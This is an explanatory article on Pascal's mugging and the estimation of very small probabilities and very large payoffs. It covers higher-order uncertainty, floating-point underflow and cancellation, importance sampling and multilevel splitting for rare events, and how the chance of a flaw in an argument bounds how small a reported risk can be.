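# Error bars and calibration in an AI's estimates of effort and payoff for very unlikely outcomes

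## What is estimated, and why very unlikely outcomes are a special case

The standard rule in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, is to pick the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a ticket with a one in ten chance of winning 50 euros has an expected value of 5 euros. The rule gives sensible answers for insurance and lotteries, but strange ones when the probability is tiny and the prize enormous. The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast but finite payoff outweighs a certain loss. It is named after Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument for religious belief based on the infinite reward of heaven. Because the payoff in the mugging is finite, objections to infinite quantities don't apply to it.

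*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a short dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet. The mugger promises to come back the next day with double the money, then with ten times as much. Pascal's credence (the probability an agent assigns to a claim) that the man will keep his word is 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal reasonably replies that he might get 100 livres with that probability, but he doubts that the mugger even owns 20,000, so his credence falls as the promise grows.

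The mugger then claims magical powers and rewords his question to ask how likely it is that he has them and will deliver on any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Because he has now fixed his credence before hearing the offer, he loses his earlier defence, and the mugger can name a payoff large enough to favour the trade. The payoff is what the agent gains if the unlikely outcome happens, here 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. The effort is the money, time, computation or alternatives the agent gives up to act, here a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected value is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to him, so Pascal hands it over.

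The arithmetic is correct. Pascal has committed himself to valuing 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000, with no upper limit on value, and to ignoring risk and delay. Anyone who thinks he should have kept the wallet has to reject the rule, one of these commitments, or one of the two numbers he multiplied.

### A payoff that outgrows its description

Bostrom took the name from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had posed the problem two years earlier. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars. He says our world is a simulation and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of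 exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and the number in the threat, with four arrows, is far larger.

Each further arrow adds one symbol to the description. In Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis depends on how long it takes to describe. If the shortest program for a hypothesis has K bits, its probability before any evidence is about 2⁻ᴷ. Suppose an extra arrow adds 8 bits. Going from two arrows to three then divides the probability by 256, while the number of lives at stake goes from under 8 trillion to a number with more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. Yudkowsky grants that magic powers from outside the simulation take many bits to describe, so their starting probability is very low. But that penalty applies only once, however many arrows the stranger adds. Yudkowsky's example is a decimal fraction with as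 many zeros as the Bible is long. Multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives more or less 3↑↑↑↑3.

Bostrom's 10¹⁸ is far smaller, roughly 2⁶⁰, so a hypothesis that takes 60 bits to state has too low a prior probability to justify giving up the wallet. Pascal could have refused by holding a lower credence. No credence that anyone could write down as a decimal would be low enough to justify refusing an offer in up-arrows.

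Most people dismiss the stranger without calculating anything. Yudkowsky was concerned about what an AI would do if it insisted on calculating such probabilities instead of dismissing them as small. There is some tiny chance that paying saves the victims and some tiny chance that it dooms them. Unless the two cancel exactly, the difference would determine what the AI does, whatever else was at stake. Yudkowsky said he had no satisfactory solution.

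Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky, turned the observation about growth rates into a theorem in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). The agent in the theorem gives some positive credence to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, and those credences have a computable lower bound. Its utility function, the numerical measure of how good an outcome is, is computable and unbounded. De Blanc constructs a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities exceed every computable function infinitely often. For infinitely many of these hypotheses, the utility is therefore larger than one divided by the probability, so infinitely many terms in the expected-value sum have a size of at least 1, and the sum never settles on a number. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the proof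 to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

For an agent of that kind, there is no right answer for an estimate to approach. Bostrom's Pascal has a milder problem, which is that he has to estimate the inputs to his sum, but the sum has a definite value once he has them.

Prompts now instruct AI systems to do this kind of calculation. Those in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tell a language model to estimate for itself the probability of an event, combine it with the costs and payoffs, and pick the choice with the better expected value. A recent preprint, *Bounding the Long Tail*, treats Pascal-type offers as a class of vulnerability in autonomous systems that maximize expected utility.

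The problem can also arise without a mugger. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue modelled on Bostrom's, the stakes come from plausible facts about the long-term future and from the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it. The problem does require both a very small probability and a very large payoff. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, objects to using the term for high stakes alone. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the same forum, argues that the term also doesn't fit the one-in-a-million risks that people routinely insure against.

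### Doubt about the outcome and doubt about the probability

Pascal does not know whether the mugger will deliver. He also does not know whether 10⁻¹⁶ is the right probability that the mugger will, meaning the probability that a faultless reading of his evidence would support. The number 10⁻¹⁶ reflects only the first doubt.

*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference with an ordinary coin and a coin from the basement of an unscrupulous gambler. The agent thinks the gambler's coin is 80 per cent likely to be fair, 10 per cent likely to land heads 60 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent likely to land tails 60 per cent of the time. The probability of heads is 50 per cent for both coins, but the agent is surer of that figure for the ordinary coin. Pearl's explanation is that the agent can think of likely discoveries that would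 change its mind only about the gambler's coin. He also adapts a medical example in which a patient at a specialist clinic has a 10 per cent chance of gastric cancer. The doctor may hesitate to act on that figure before asking any questions. If the figure is still 10 per cent afterwards, the doctor may act on it, because further questions would no longer change it much.

For a single bet, however, the extra doubt makes no difference. An agent that has no idea which way the coin leans can only take the average and bet as though the coin were fair. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) argues more generally that an agent can always replace probabilities about probabilities with ordinary ones by averaging over the possibilities. This suggests that Pascal might as well ignore his doubt about the probability and use his best single estimate.

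At 50 per cent that advice is usually harmless, because there is little room for error. No probability exceeds 1, so an agent that estimates 50 per cent has undervalued the bet by a factor of two at most. It may have overvalued the bet by more, if the coin has two tails, but a few tosses would reveal that. If the estimate is 10⁻¹⁶, the true probability could be up to 10¹⁶ times higher, or lower by any factor. The table compares a bet on the gambler's coin that costs 1 and pays 3 on heads with the mugger's offer, which also costs 1.

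| Offer | Right probability | Expected value | Worth the cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, pays 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Coin, pays 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Coin, pays 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Mugger, pays 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹³ | 100,000 | Yes |
| Mugger, pays 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 100 | Yes |
| Mugger, pays 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.1 | No |

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, points out that the difference between probabilities of 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁹ separates a good deal from a bad one. Confusing the two is an absolute error of less than 10⁻¹⁶, about a quadrillion times smaller than the gambler's 0.1.

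A small error can also flip a close bet on a coin. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) makes this point about errors in a probability and adds that errors in a probability about probabilities can have the same effect. A bet that returns 2.1 times the stake on heads is worth 1.05 times the stake if the chance of heads is 50 per cent, but 0.84 times if it is 40 per cent. An agent that took the chance to be 50 per cent when it was 40 would lose, on average, about a sixth of its stake. By contrast, Pascal's calculation implies that he should give as many as 100 happy days for an offer that is worth a tenth of a day at a probability of 10⁻¹⁹.

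Averaging does not solve Pascal's problem. Suppose he thinks there is a one in ten chance that the right probability is 10⁻¹⁶ and a nine in ten chance that it is 10⁻¹⁹. The average is about 10⁻¹⁷, so the offer is worth about 10, and by the rule he should pay. If the one in ten chance is lowered to one in a thousand, the average drops to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, the offer is worth about 0.2, and he should not pay. In both cases he believes the higher figure is probably wrong, but his decision depends on how likely he thinks it is to be right. This doubt about the probability largely determines the average, whereas in the coin example it hardly affected it.

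Errors of this kind are easier to follow on a logarithmic scale. The log odds of a probability p are log₁₀(p/(1−p)), which is 0 for a probability of one half and almost exactly −16 for 10⁻¹⁶. Changing the coin's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 shifts its log odds by 0.18, while changing the mugger's from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁹ shifts them by 3. Error bars state how far an estimate may lie from the right value, as a range or a distribution. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so someone who says "10⁻¹⁶, and very probably between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹²" has given error bars of four orders of magnitude on either side.

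Calibration, by contrast, is a property of a whole set of estimates. An agent is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives probability p, a share p turn out true. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on 200 days should see rain on about 20 of them. An agent could be calibrated over many claims and still have the wrong estimate for one particular mugger. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, it would have to make about 10 quadrillion claims to expect one to come true.

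### How well an agent knows each quantity

In Bostrom's dialogue, the cost stays at one wallet while Pascal's credence falls by thirteen orders of magnitude and the promised payoff rises from 20 livres to more happy days than there have been days since the universe began. What an action requires is typically easier to estimate than a tiny probability or a huge payoff, because an agent can usually look it up or learn it from similar actions, and it finds out fairly soon whether it was right.

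In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three AI agents to forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, from exam questions to automated research, and then timed them in separate runs. The forecasts were off by a typical factor of 2.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 2.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most forecasts were too high. An error of 3.8 times is large enough to ruin a schedule, but it is only slightly more than half an order of magnitude.

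Computation is harder to predict. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight somewhat older models repair real software faults, four times each, and counted the tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. On the same fault, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in the extreme case used 30 times as many tokens. The models' own predictions were too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Estimates for large human projects can be even further off. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, report that overruns in information technology follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. So estimates are ordinarily "within a small factor", but not always. Even so, a thirtyfold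 error is about one and a half orders of magnitude, half of what it took to spoil Pascal's bargain.

This reassurance does not apply to one component of effort, the value of forgone alternatives. If the best alternative is itself a long shot, its value is as uncertain as that of the mugger's offer.

The payoff has no such anchor. Pascal has only the mugger's word for the number of days, and he must still decide what they are worth to him. Russell's sequel ends with Pascal's friend asking how confident he really is about his utilities. How he values the days can matter as much as the probability does. If the worth of extra life grew with the square root of its length, so that 100 days were ten times as good as one, then 10¹⁸ days would be worth 10⁹ and the offer would have an expected value of 10⁻⁷. This change lowers the expected value by nine orders of magnitude, even though his credence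 stays the same.

Expected value is probability times payoff, so errors in the two estimates multiply. If the probability is 1,000 times too high and the payoff is 100 times too high, the offer looks 100,000 times better than it is. The agent also cannot safely estimate the two separately, because the size of a promised payoff can be a reason to doubt the promise. Pascal recognized this when the mugger offered 20,000 livres, but by the time the offer reached 10¹⁸ days, he had agreed to a probability that ignored its size.

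## How calculation loses precision at very small and very large numbers

Even with the right probability and the right payoff, a computer can get the answer wrong because it gives each number a fixed amount of memory. The usual format stores a number in 64 bits as M × 2ᵉ, where M carries the digits and the exponent e sets the scale, as in scientific notation. M has 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits, as Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues explain in their survey *Floating-point arithmetic* (2023). The computer rounds every result to the nearest number of this form, which normally introduces an error of at most about one part in 10¹⁶.

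The gap between one double-precision number and the next depends on their size. Just below 1 it is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the computer stores 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1. An agent might record the chance that the mugger will not pay, then subtract it from 1 to recover the chance that he will. If the chance that he will pay is 10⁻¹⁷, the agent gets zero. If it is 10⁻¹⁶, as Pascal estimates, the agent gets 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is 11 per cent too high. The agent could have avoided both errors by storing the small number itself, because the gaps between numbers are much smaller near zero.

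Near 10²⁰, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 16,384 apart. An agent that subtracts a cost of 5 from a payoff of 10²⁰ gets 10²⁰ back, as it does with any cost below 8,192. It can subtract 5 a million times and still have 10²⁰, although the total cost is 5 million. Boldo and colleagues call this kind of error stagnation. If the agent adds up the costs first and subtracts the total, the result falls by almost 5 million.

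### Numbers that go out of range

The exponent also has limits. A result too large for the format overflows, and the computer normally replaces it with infinity. A result too close to zero underflows, which means it loses digits or, if it is small enough, becomes zero. These limits are much tighter in the narrower formats that, according to Boldo and colleagues, people now use to train neural networks.

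| Format | Decimal digits | Smallest positive number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (binary16) | about 3 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁴ |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | about 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit | about 7 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 64-bit | about 16 | 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

The 16-bit floating-point format, binary16, rounds a one-in-a-billion chance to zero. Even the 64-bit format can't represent some of the starting probabilities in Solomonoff induction, which halve with each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program. Once that program reaches 1,075 bits, about 134 characters of text, the computer stores the hypothesis's starting probability as zero.

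Yudkowsky's stranger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths, a number that overflows to infinity in this format. The probability that Yudkowsky sets against it, a decimal as long as the Bible, underflows to zero. The standard for computer arithmetic defines zero times infinity as a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether this value is larger or smaller than something else is false. A program written to pay the stranger only if the expected value exceeds five dollars would therefore refuse, while one written to pay unless the expected value is below five dollars would pay.

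For less extreme numbers, the usual remedy is to store logarithms. A probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ and a payoff of 10⁴⁰² are both out of range, but their base-10 logarithms are −400 and 402. Adding these gives 2, the logarithm of the expected value, which is therefore 100. This method fails for the threat made by Yudkowsky's stranger, because taking a logarithm removes only one level from a tower of exponents, and the tower in the threat is so tall that its logarithm is also out of range.

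Adding probabilities is harder than multiplying them, because the agent has to leave the logarithmic scale to do it. Suppose an outcome can come about in two ways, whose probabilities have natural logarithms of −1,000 and −1,001. If the agent converts both to ordinary probabilities, adds them and takes the logarithm of the sum, it gets minus infinity. Both probabilities underflow to zero, because the 64-bit format can't represent a probability whose natural logarithm is below about −744.

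The log-sum-exp formula avoids this by setting the largest logarithm, a, aside before converting anything:

log(eˣ¹ + eˣ² + …) = a + log(eˣ¹⁻ᵃ + eˣ²⁻ᵃ + …)

Here a is −1,000, and the remaining exponents are 0 and −1. Their exponentials, 1 and 0.368, add up to 1.368. The logarithm of 1.368 is 0.313, and adding a gives −999.687. Other terms may still underflow after the shift, but they are negligible next to the largest term, which is 1. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) derives bounds on the rounding error and finds that the shifted formula is about as accurate as the unshifted one.

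A related trick deals with numbers very close to 1. If a component has a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of failing on each use, the chance of at least one failure in 10¹⁵ uses is 1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁷)^(10¹⁵), or about 1 per cent. A computer that evaluates this directly rounds the bracket to 1 and returns zero. Many programming languages have a function called log1p that calculates the logarithm of 1 + x accurately even when x is tiny. It gives the logarithm of the bracket as −10⁻¹⁷, and multiplying by 10¹⁵ gives −0.01. The chance of no failure is therefore e⁻⁰·⁰¹, or 0.99005, and the chance of at least one is 0.00995.

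The same loss can affect ordinary calculations. Goldberg's *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* gives the example of someone who saves $100 a day for a year at 6 per cent interest, compounded daily. With 24 binary digits, as in the 32-bit format, the standard formula gives $37,615.45 instead of the exact $37,614.05. Adding the daily interest rate of about 0.00016 to 1 loses some of the rate's digits, and raising the result to the 365th power magnifies the error. Using an accurately computed logarithm to calculate the power brings the answer to within two cents.

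### When two expected values nearly cancel

An agent that chooses between actions subtracts one expected value from another, which can turn a small relative rounding error into a large one. Goldberg illustrates this with three-digit arithmetic. With b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28, the exact value of b² − 4ac is 0.0292. But b² rounds to 11.2 and 4ac rounds to 11.1, so the computed difference is 0.1, more than three times too large. The subtraction is exact. The multiplications introduced errors of less than half a per cent, which became serious only when the leading digits cancelled. Goldberg calls this catastrophic cancellation, and calls cancellation benign when the numbers being subtracted have no rounding error.

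A similar problem can arise when calculating how an everyday action affects the long-term future. Suppose the chance of a good future is 30 per cent, the good future is worth 10²⁰, and the action raises its chance by 10⁻¹⁷. The action is worth 10⁻¹⁷ × 10²⁰ = 1,000. But near 0.3, the gap between neighbouring numbers the computer can store is 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The computer rounds 0.3 + 10⁻¹⁷ back to 0.3, so the expected value is the same with and without the action, and the action's calculated worth is zero. If the action raised the chance by 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, the computer would round this up to a full gap. Subtracting the stored chances and multiplying by 10²⁰ would then give about 5,600 instead of 3,000.

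The best solution is to rearrange the formula to leave out the large common part. An agent that stores the change of 10⁻¹⁷ and multiplies it by 10²⁰ gets 1,000. Working in logarithms would not have helped, because 0.3 and 0.3 + 10⁻¹⁷ have almost the same logarithm. Negative numbers also have no real logarithm, so the agent has to total its gains and losses separately and subtract at the end, where the two can again nearly cancel.

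If the calculation can't be rearranged, arbitrary-precision software can keep as many digits as the user specifies, but it runs more slowly. With 40 digits, 0.3 + 10⁻¹⁷ and 0.3 are stored as different numbers.

None of this helps if the inputs are poor. Suppose the agent estimates the chance of a good future twice, once with the action and once without, and each estimate may be off by one percentage point. An error of that size shifts the expected value by 0.01 × 10²⁰ = 10¹⁸, when the agent wants to measure a difference of 1,000. Calculating with forty digits would not remove the error. Goldberg notes that cancellation can be benign with exact inputs but catastrophic when the inputs only approximate a measured quantity. The agent would have to estimate the change in probability directly, from evidence about what the action does, and it may have no such evidence.

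### How errors in the inputs multiply

People usually estimate a probability like 10⁻¹⁰ by breaking the event into a chain of conditions, estimating the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplying. With ten conditions that each have a chance of 0.1, the computer performs nine multiplications, and the rounding errors add up to about one part in 10¹⁵ at most. Each of the ten estimates might also be uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that its base-10 logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.30, the logarithm of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, the right value lies within a factor of 2 of the estimate about two times in three.

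The ten errors add on the logarithmic scale. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their total is √10 × 0.30 = 0.95, which corresponds to a factor of 10⁰·⁹⁵, or about 9. If all ten err in the same direction by a factor of 2, the product is off by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰, the range is roughly 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁹ in the first case and 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁷ in the second.

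Most real cases fall between these two. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the standard deviation of the total is 0.30 × √(10 × (1 + 9r)).

| Correlation between errors | Product uncertain by a factor of about |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 171 |
| 1 | 1,024 |

Even a weak correlation between the errors in the ten estimates more than doubles the uncertainty. There is good reason to expect some correlation, because the same person often makes all ten estimates, with the same temperament and background reading. Someone who is too hopeful about the third condition is probably too hopeful about the seventh. The product is 10⁻¹⁰ in every row of the table, so it can't be used to detect the correlation.

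Breaking an estimate into more conditions does not automatically help either. Twenty conditions, each uncertain by a factor of 2, have a product uncertain by a factor of about 22 if the errors are independent and about a million if they all go in the same direction. The extra conditions help only if the agent can estimate each of them more accurately.

Errors grow much less when positive numbers are added than when they are multiplied. If an outcome can happen in any of ten separate ways and each estimate is within a factor of 2 of the right value, the total is also within a factor of 2. A long list of possible causes is therefore safer than a long chain of necessary conditions, although the agent may have left a cause off the list.

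### Estimating a small probability by sampling

If the agent can simulate the process, it can count how often the event happens instead of multiplying guesses. In n independent simulations, an event of probability p should occur about np times, give or take √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, give the exact expression, √((1 − p)/(np)), which is almost the same when p is small.

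The agent needs to see the event about 100 times to estimate its probability, p, to within about 10 per cent. If p is 10⁻⁹, that takes about 10¹¹ simulations, or a little over three years at a thousand per second. If p is Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶, it takes about 32 million years. *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (Cérou and Guyader, 2007) calls plain sampling unreasonable for probabilities below 10⁻⁹.

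With too few samples, the estimated probability of a rare event is usually zero. Suppose the agent runs a million simulations of an event with probability 10⁻⁹. In about 999 cases out of 1,000, the event never happens and the estimate is zero. In the remaining case it happens once, and the estimate is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too high. The method is unbiased because these estimates average out to 10⁻⁹, but no single estimate is close to that value. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that sampling estimates like these cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰, and tests several alternatives on small models. An agent that multiplies a sampling estimate by a payoff will usually ignore the event, however large the payoff is.

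An agent can use importance sampling to observe a rare event more often. It simulates a different process in which the event is common, then corrects for the change. The agent draws each sample x from a new distribution q instead of the original distribution p. It records p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs and zero if it doesn't. The average of these numbers is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability under p.

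The chance that 30 tosses of a fair coin all land heads is 2⁻³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. To estimate it, the agent simulates a biased coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. This coin gives 30 heads with probability 0.9³⁰, about 4.2 per cent, so 10,000 simulated series contain about 424 successes. The agent weights each success by (0.5/0.9)³⁰, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, because the fair coin is that much less likely to produce 30 heads. Multiplying 0.042 by this weight gives 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a relative error of about 5 per cent. Simulating the fair coin directly would take more than 400 billion series to reach the same relative error.

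To use this method, the agent must know how likely each sample is under both distributions and roughly where the event lies. If the event is changed to "30 heads or 30 tails", its probability doubles, but the biased coin gives 30 tails with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so the agent will never see it. The estimate stays at 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, half the right value, and the error estimated from the scatter among the samples is still 5 per cent. In theory the estimate remains unbiased, but only because a run of 30 tails, if it ever came up, would carry a weight of almost 10²¹. The true standard deviation is therefore far larger than for plain sampling. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) notes that it is not hard to find cases in which importance sampling does much worse than plain sampling, even when the new distribution comes from a standard rule of thumb.

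Sampling with a coin biased towards heads still finds one of the two ways the event can happen. If the agent's new distribution misses every way the event can happen, the estimate is zero again. Wu and Hilton observe that this is likely whenever inputs that trigger the event are hard to find, so the method is least reliable for events that are both rare and poorly understood.

**Multilevel splitting.** The agent can also approach the event in stages. Suppose it wants the chance that a river rises nine metres above normal in a given year, and each further metre is ten times less likely than the last. It proceeds as follows:

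1. It simulates 10,000 years and counts those in which the river rises at least one metre. About a tenth of them do.
2. It draws 10,000 new years from among those in which the river rises at least one metre, and counts how many reach two metres.
3. It repeats this for each metre up to nine, and multiplies the nine fractions.

The product of the nine fractions, each about 0.1, is about 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. Each fraction comes from 10,000 simulated years, so its relative error is √(0.9/(10,000 × 0.1)), or 3 per cent. In the ideal case the nine errors are independent, and the product's relative error is √9 × 3 = 9 per cent. The agent has used 90,000 simulated years, while plain sampling would need about 120 billion for the same accuracy.

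An adaptive version of splitting, which Cérou and Guyader helped to develop, doesn't require choosing the levels beforehand. It ranks the samples by height, discards the lowest, replaces it with a new sample from above that height, and repeats until every sample has reached the target. The number of rounds then determines the estimate. Bréhier and colleagues show that with n samples and a probability p, the relative error is about √(−ln p/n), or 4.6 per cent for 10,000 samples and a probability of 10⁻⁹. They also show that the computation needed for a fixed accuracy grows roughly with the square of ln p. Going from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁶ therefore takes about three times as much computation with splitting, and ten million times as much with plain sampling.

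These figures assume that at every stage the agent can draw independent samples from the years that passed the previous level. Bréhier and colleagues call this assumption "a severe limitation". In practice the agent usually copies years that passed and makes small random changes to the copies, keeping only changes that leave the river above the level. The copies resemble the originals, so the 10,000 samples hold less information than 10,000 independent ones.

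Estimating the chance of a rare flood by copying simulated years and slightly changing their rainfall can miss a whole cause. Suppose that in a given year heavy rain produces a nine-metre flood with probability 10⁻⁹, and a dam burst upstream produces one with probability 10⁻⁶. The first 10,000 simulated years will almost certainly include no dam burst, and small changes to the rainfall in copies of those years will not add one. The agent then finishes with an estimate near 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low. Independent samples of years in which the river rises four metres would reveal the dam burst, because it accounts for about 1 per cent of them.

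Splitting can also return zero. If the levels are fixed in advance and one is too far beyond the level before it, the samples may all fail to reach it. With 10,000 samples and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the next level, this happens in 99 runs out of 100, and one zero among the fractions makes the whole product zero. The adaptive version avoids such gaps by choosing levels that some samples have already passed, but it needs a measure of progress that rises gradually towards the event, such as a river's height in the case of a flood. If an event has no intermediate stages, the method has no way to rank the samples.

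Both methods estimate the probability of the event in the simulated process, which may differ from its probability in the world. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes this point about its own version of splitting, which samples from a fitted distribution and is unbiased only to the extent that the fit is right. Even a slight misfit matters. If the coin in the earlier example really lands heads 52 per cent of the time, the chance of 30 heads is (0.52/0.5)³⁰, or about 3.2, times the chance for a fair coin. An agent that assumes a fair coin and increases its samples from 10,000 to a million will cut the sampling error from about 5 per cent to half a per cent, but its estimate will still be too low by a factor of 3.2.

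## When the argument behind the number may be wrong

An agent that has assumed the wrong coin will not find this out by simulating more tosses. The mistake is in the reasoning behind the simulation, and any calculated probability can contain one like it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that when scientists calculate a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, that figure is the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Anyone who has to act on the figure must also allow for a hidden flaw in the argument.

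Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The scientists supply only P(X|A), here 10⁻⁹. Suppose a reader finds the argument very solid and gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that even if it is flawed, the disaster has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first term is then just under 10⁻⁹, the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, and the total is about a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much likelier explanation than a one in a billion accident.

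The table applies the same allowance for error to other reported figures.

| Reported probability | Probability after allowing for error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻² | almost none |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 per cent |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 times |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 10¹⁴ times |

Once the reported probability is below about one in a million, lowering it further no longer changes the reader's estimate. Even a proof that the disaster is impossible would leave that estimate at 10⁻⁶, because the proof could be wrong.

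Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument that puts a risk at 10⁻⁹ should raise the estimate, even though a flawed argument could also have overstated the risk. Practically any value of P(X|not A) will be higher than 10⁻⁹. For the same reason, doubt about an argument lowers a probability that is very close to 1.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point in *Confidence Levels Inside and Outside an Argument* (2010). He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That is the confidence inside the argument, and the confidence outside it also has to allow for a bug in the program, a confused modeller or a staff member who swapped the candidates' names, each of which happens more often than once in a billion times. If the model is worthless, Alexander suggests believing whatever one would have believed without it, which is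 50 per cent for a two-candidate election if one knows nothing else about it. If the model has a one in a thousand chance of being worthless, the incumbent's chance of losing is therefore about one in 2,000.

To think about P(X|not A), the harder of the two unknown terms, the agent can fall back on its prior, as it does in shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate towards the prior. The prior for a physics experiment destroying the Earth is much lower than 50 per cent, but it is hard to say how much lower.

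### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might take Newton's account of gravity as the theory. The model applies it to particular bodies with particular positions, speeds and masses, and leaves others out. The calculation works out what follows from the model. The argument is sound if the theory and the model are adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, and the calculation is correct. Its probability is therefore

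P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

if mistakes in calculation are independent of the other two. With values of 99.9, 99 and 99 per cent, the argument has about a 2 per cent chance of being flawed.

Calculations are wrong surprisingly often. In the hospital studies that Ord and colleagues collected, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involved a dosing error, even though a patient's life could depend on the calculation. They think risk analysts are probably more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a one in a thousand chance of error per simple calculation. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another was designed for metric ones.

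Their example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954. Its designers, experts who knew the stakes were high, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew.

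Ord and colleagues illustrate a failed theory with the example of Lord Kelvin, who used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The Earth is more than a hundred times older than he thought, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

Ord and colleagues estimate the overall rate of serious flaws from retractions, the formal withdrawals of published papers. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher still, though Ord and colleagues accept that physics may be more reliable than medicine.

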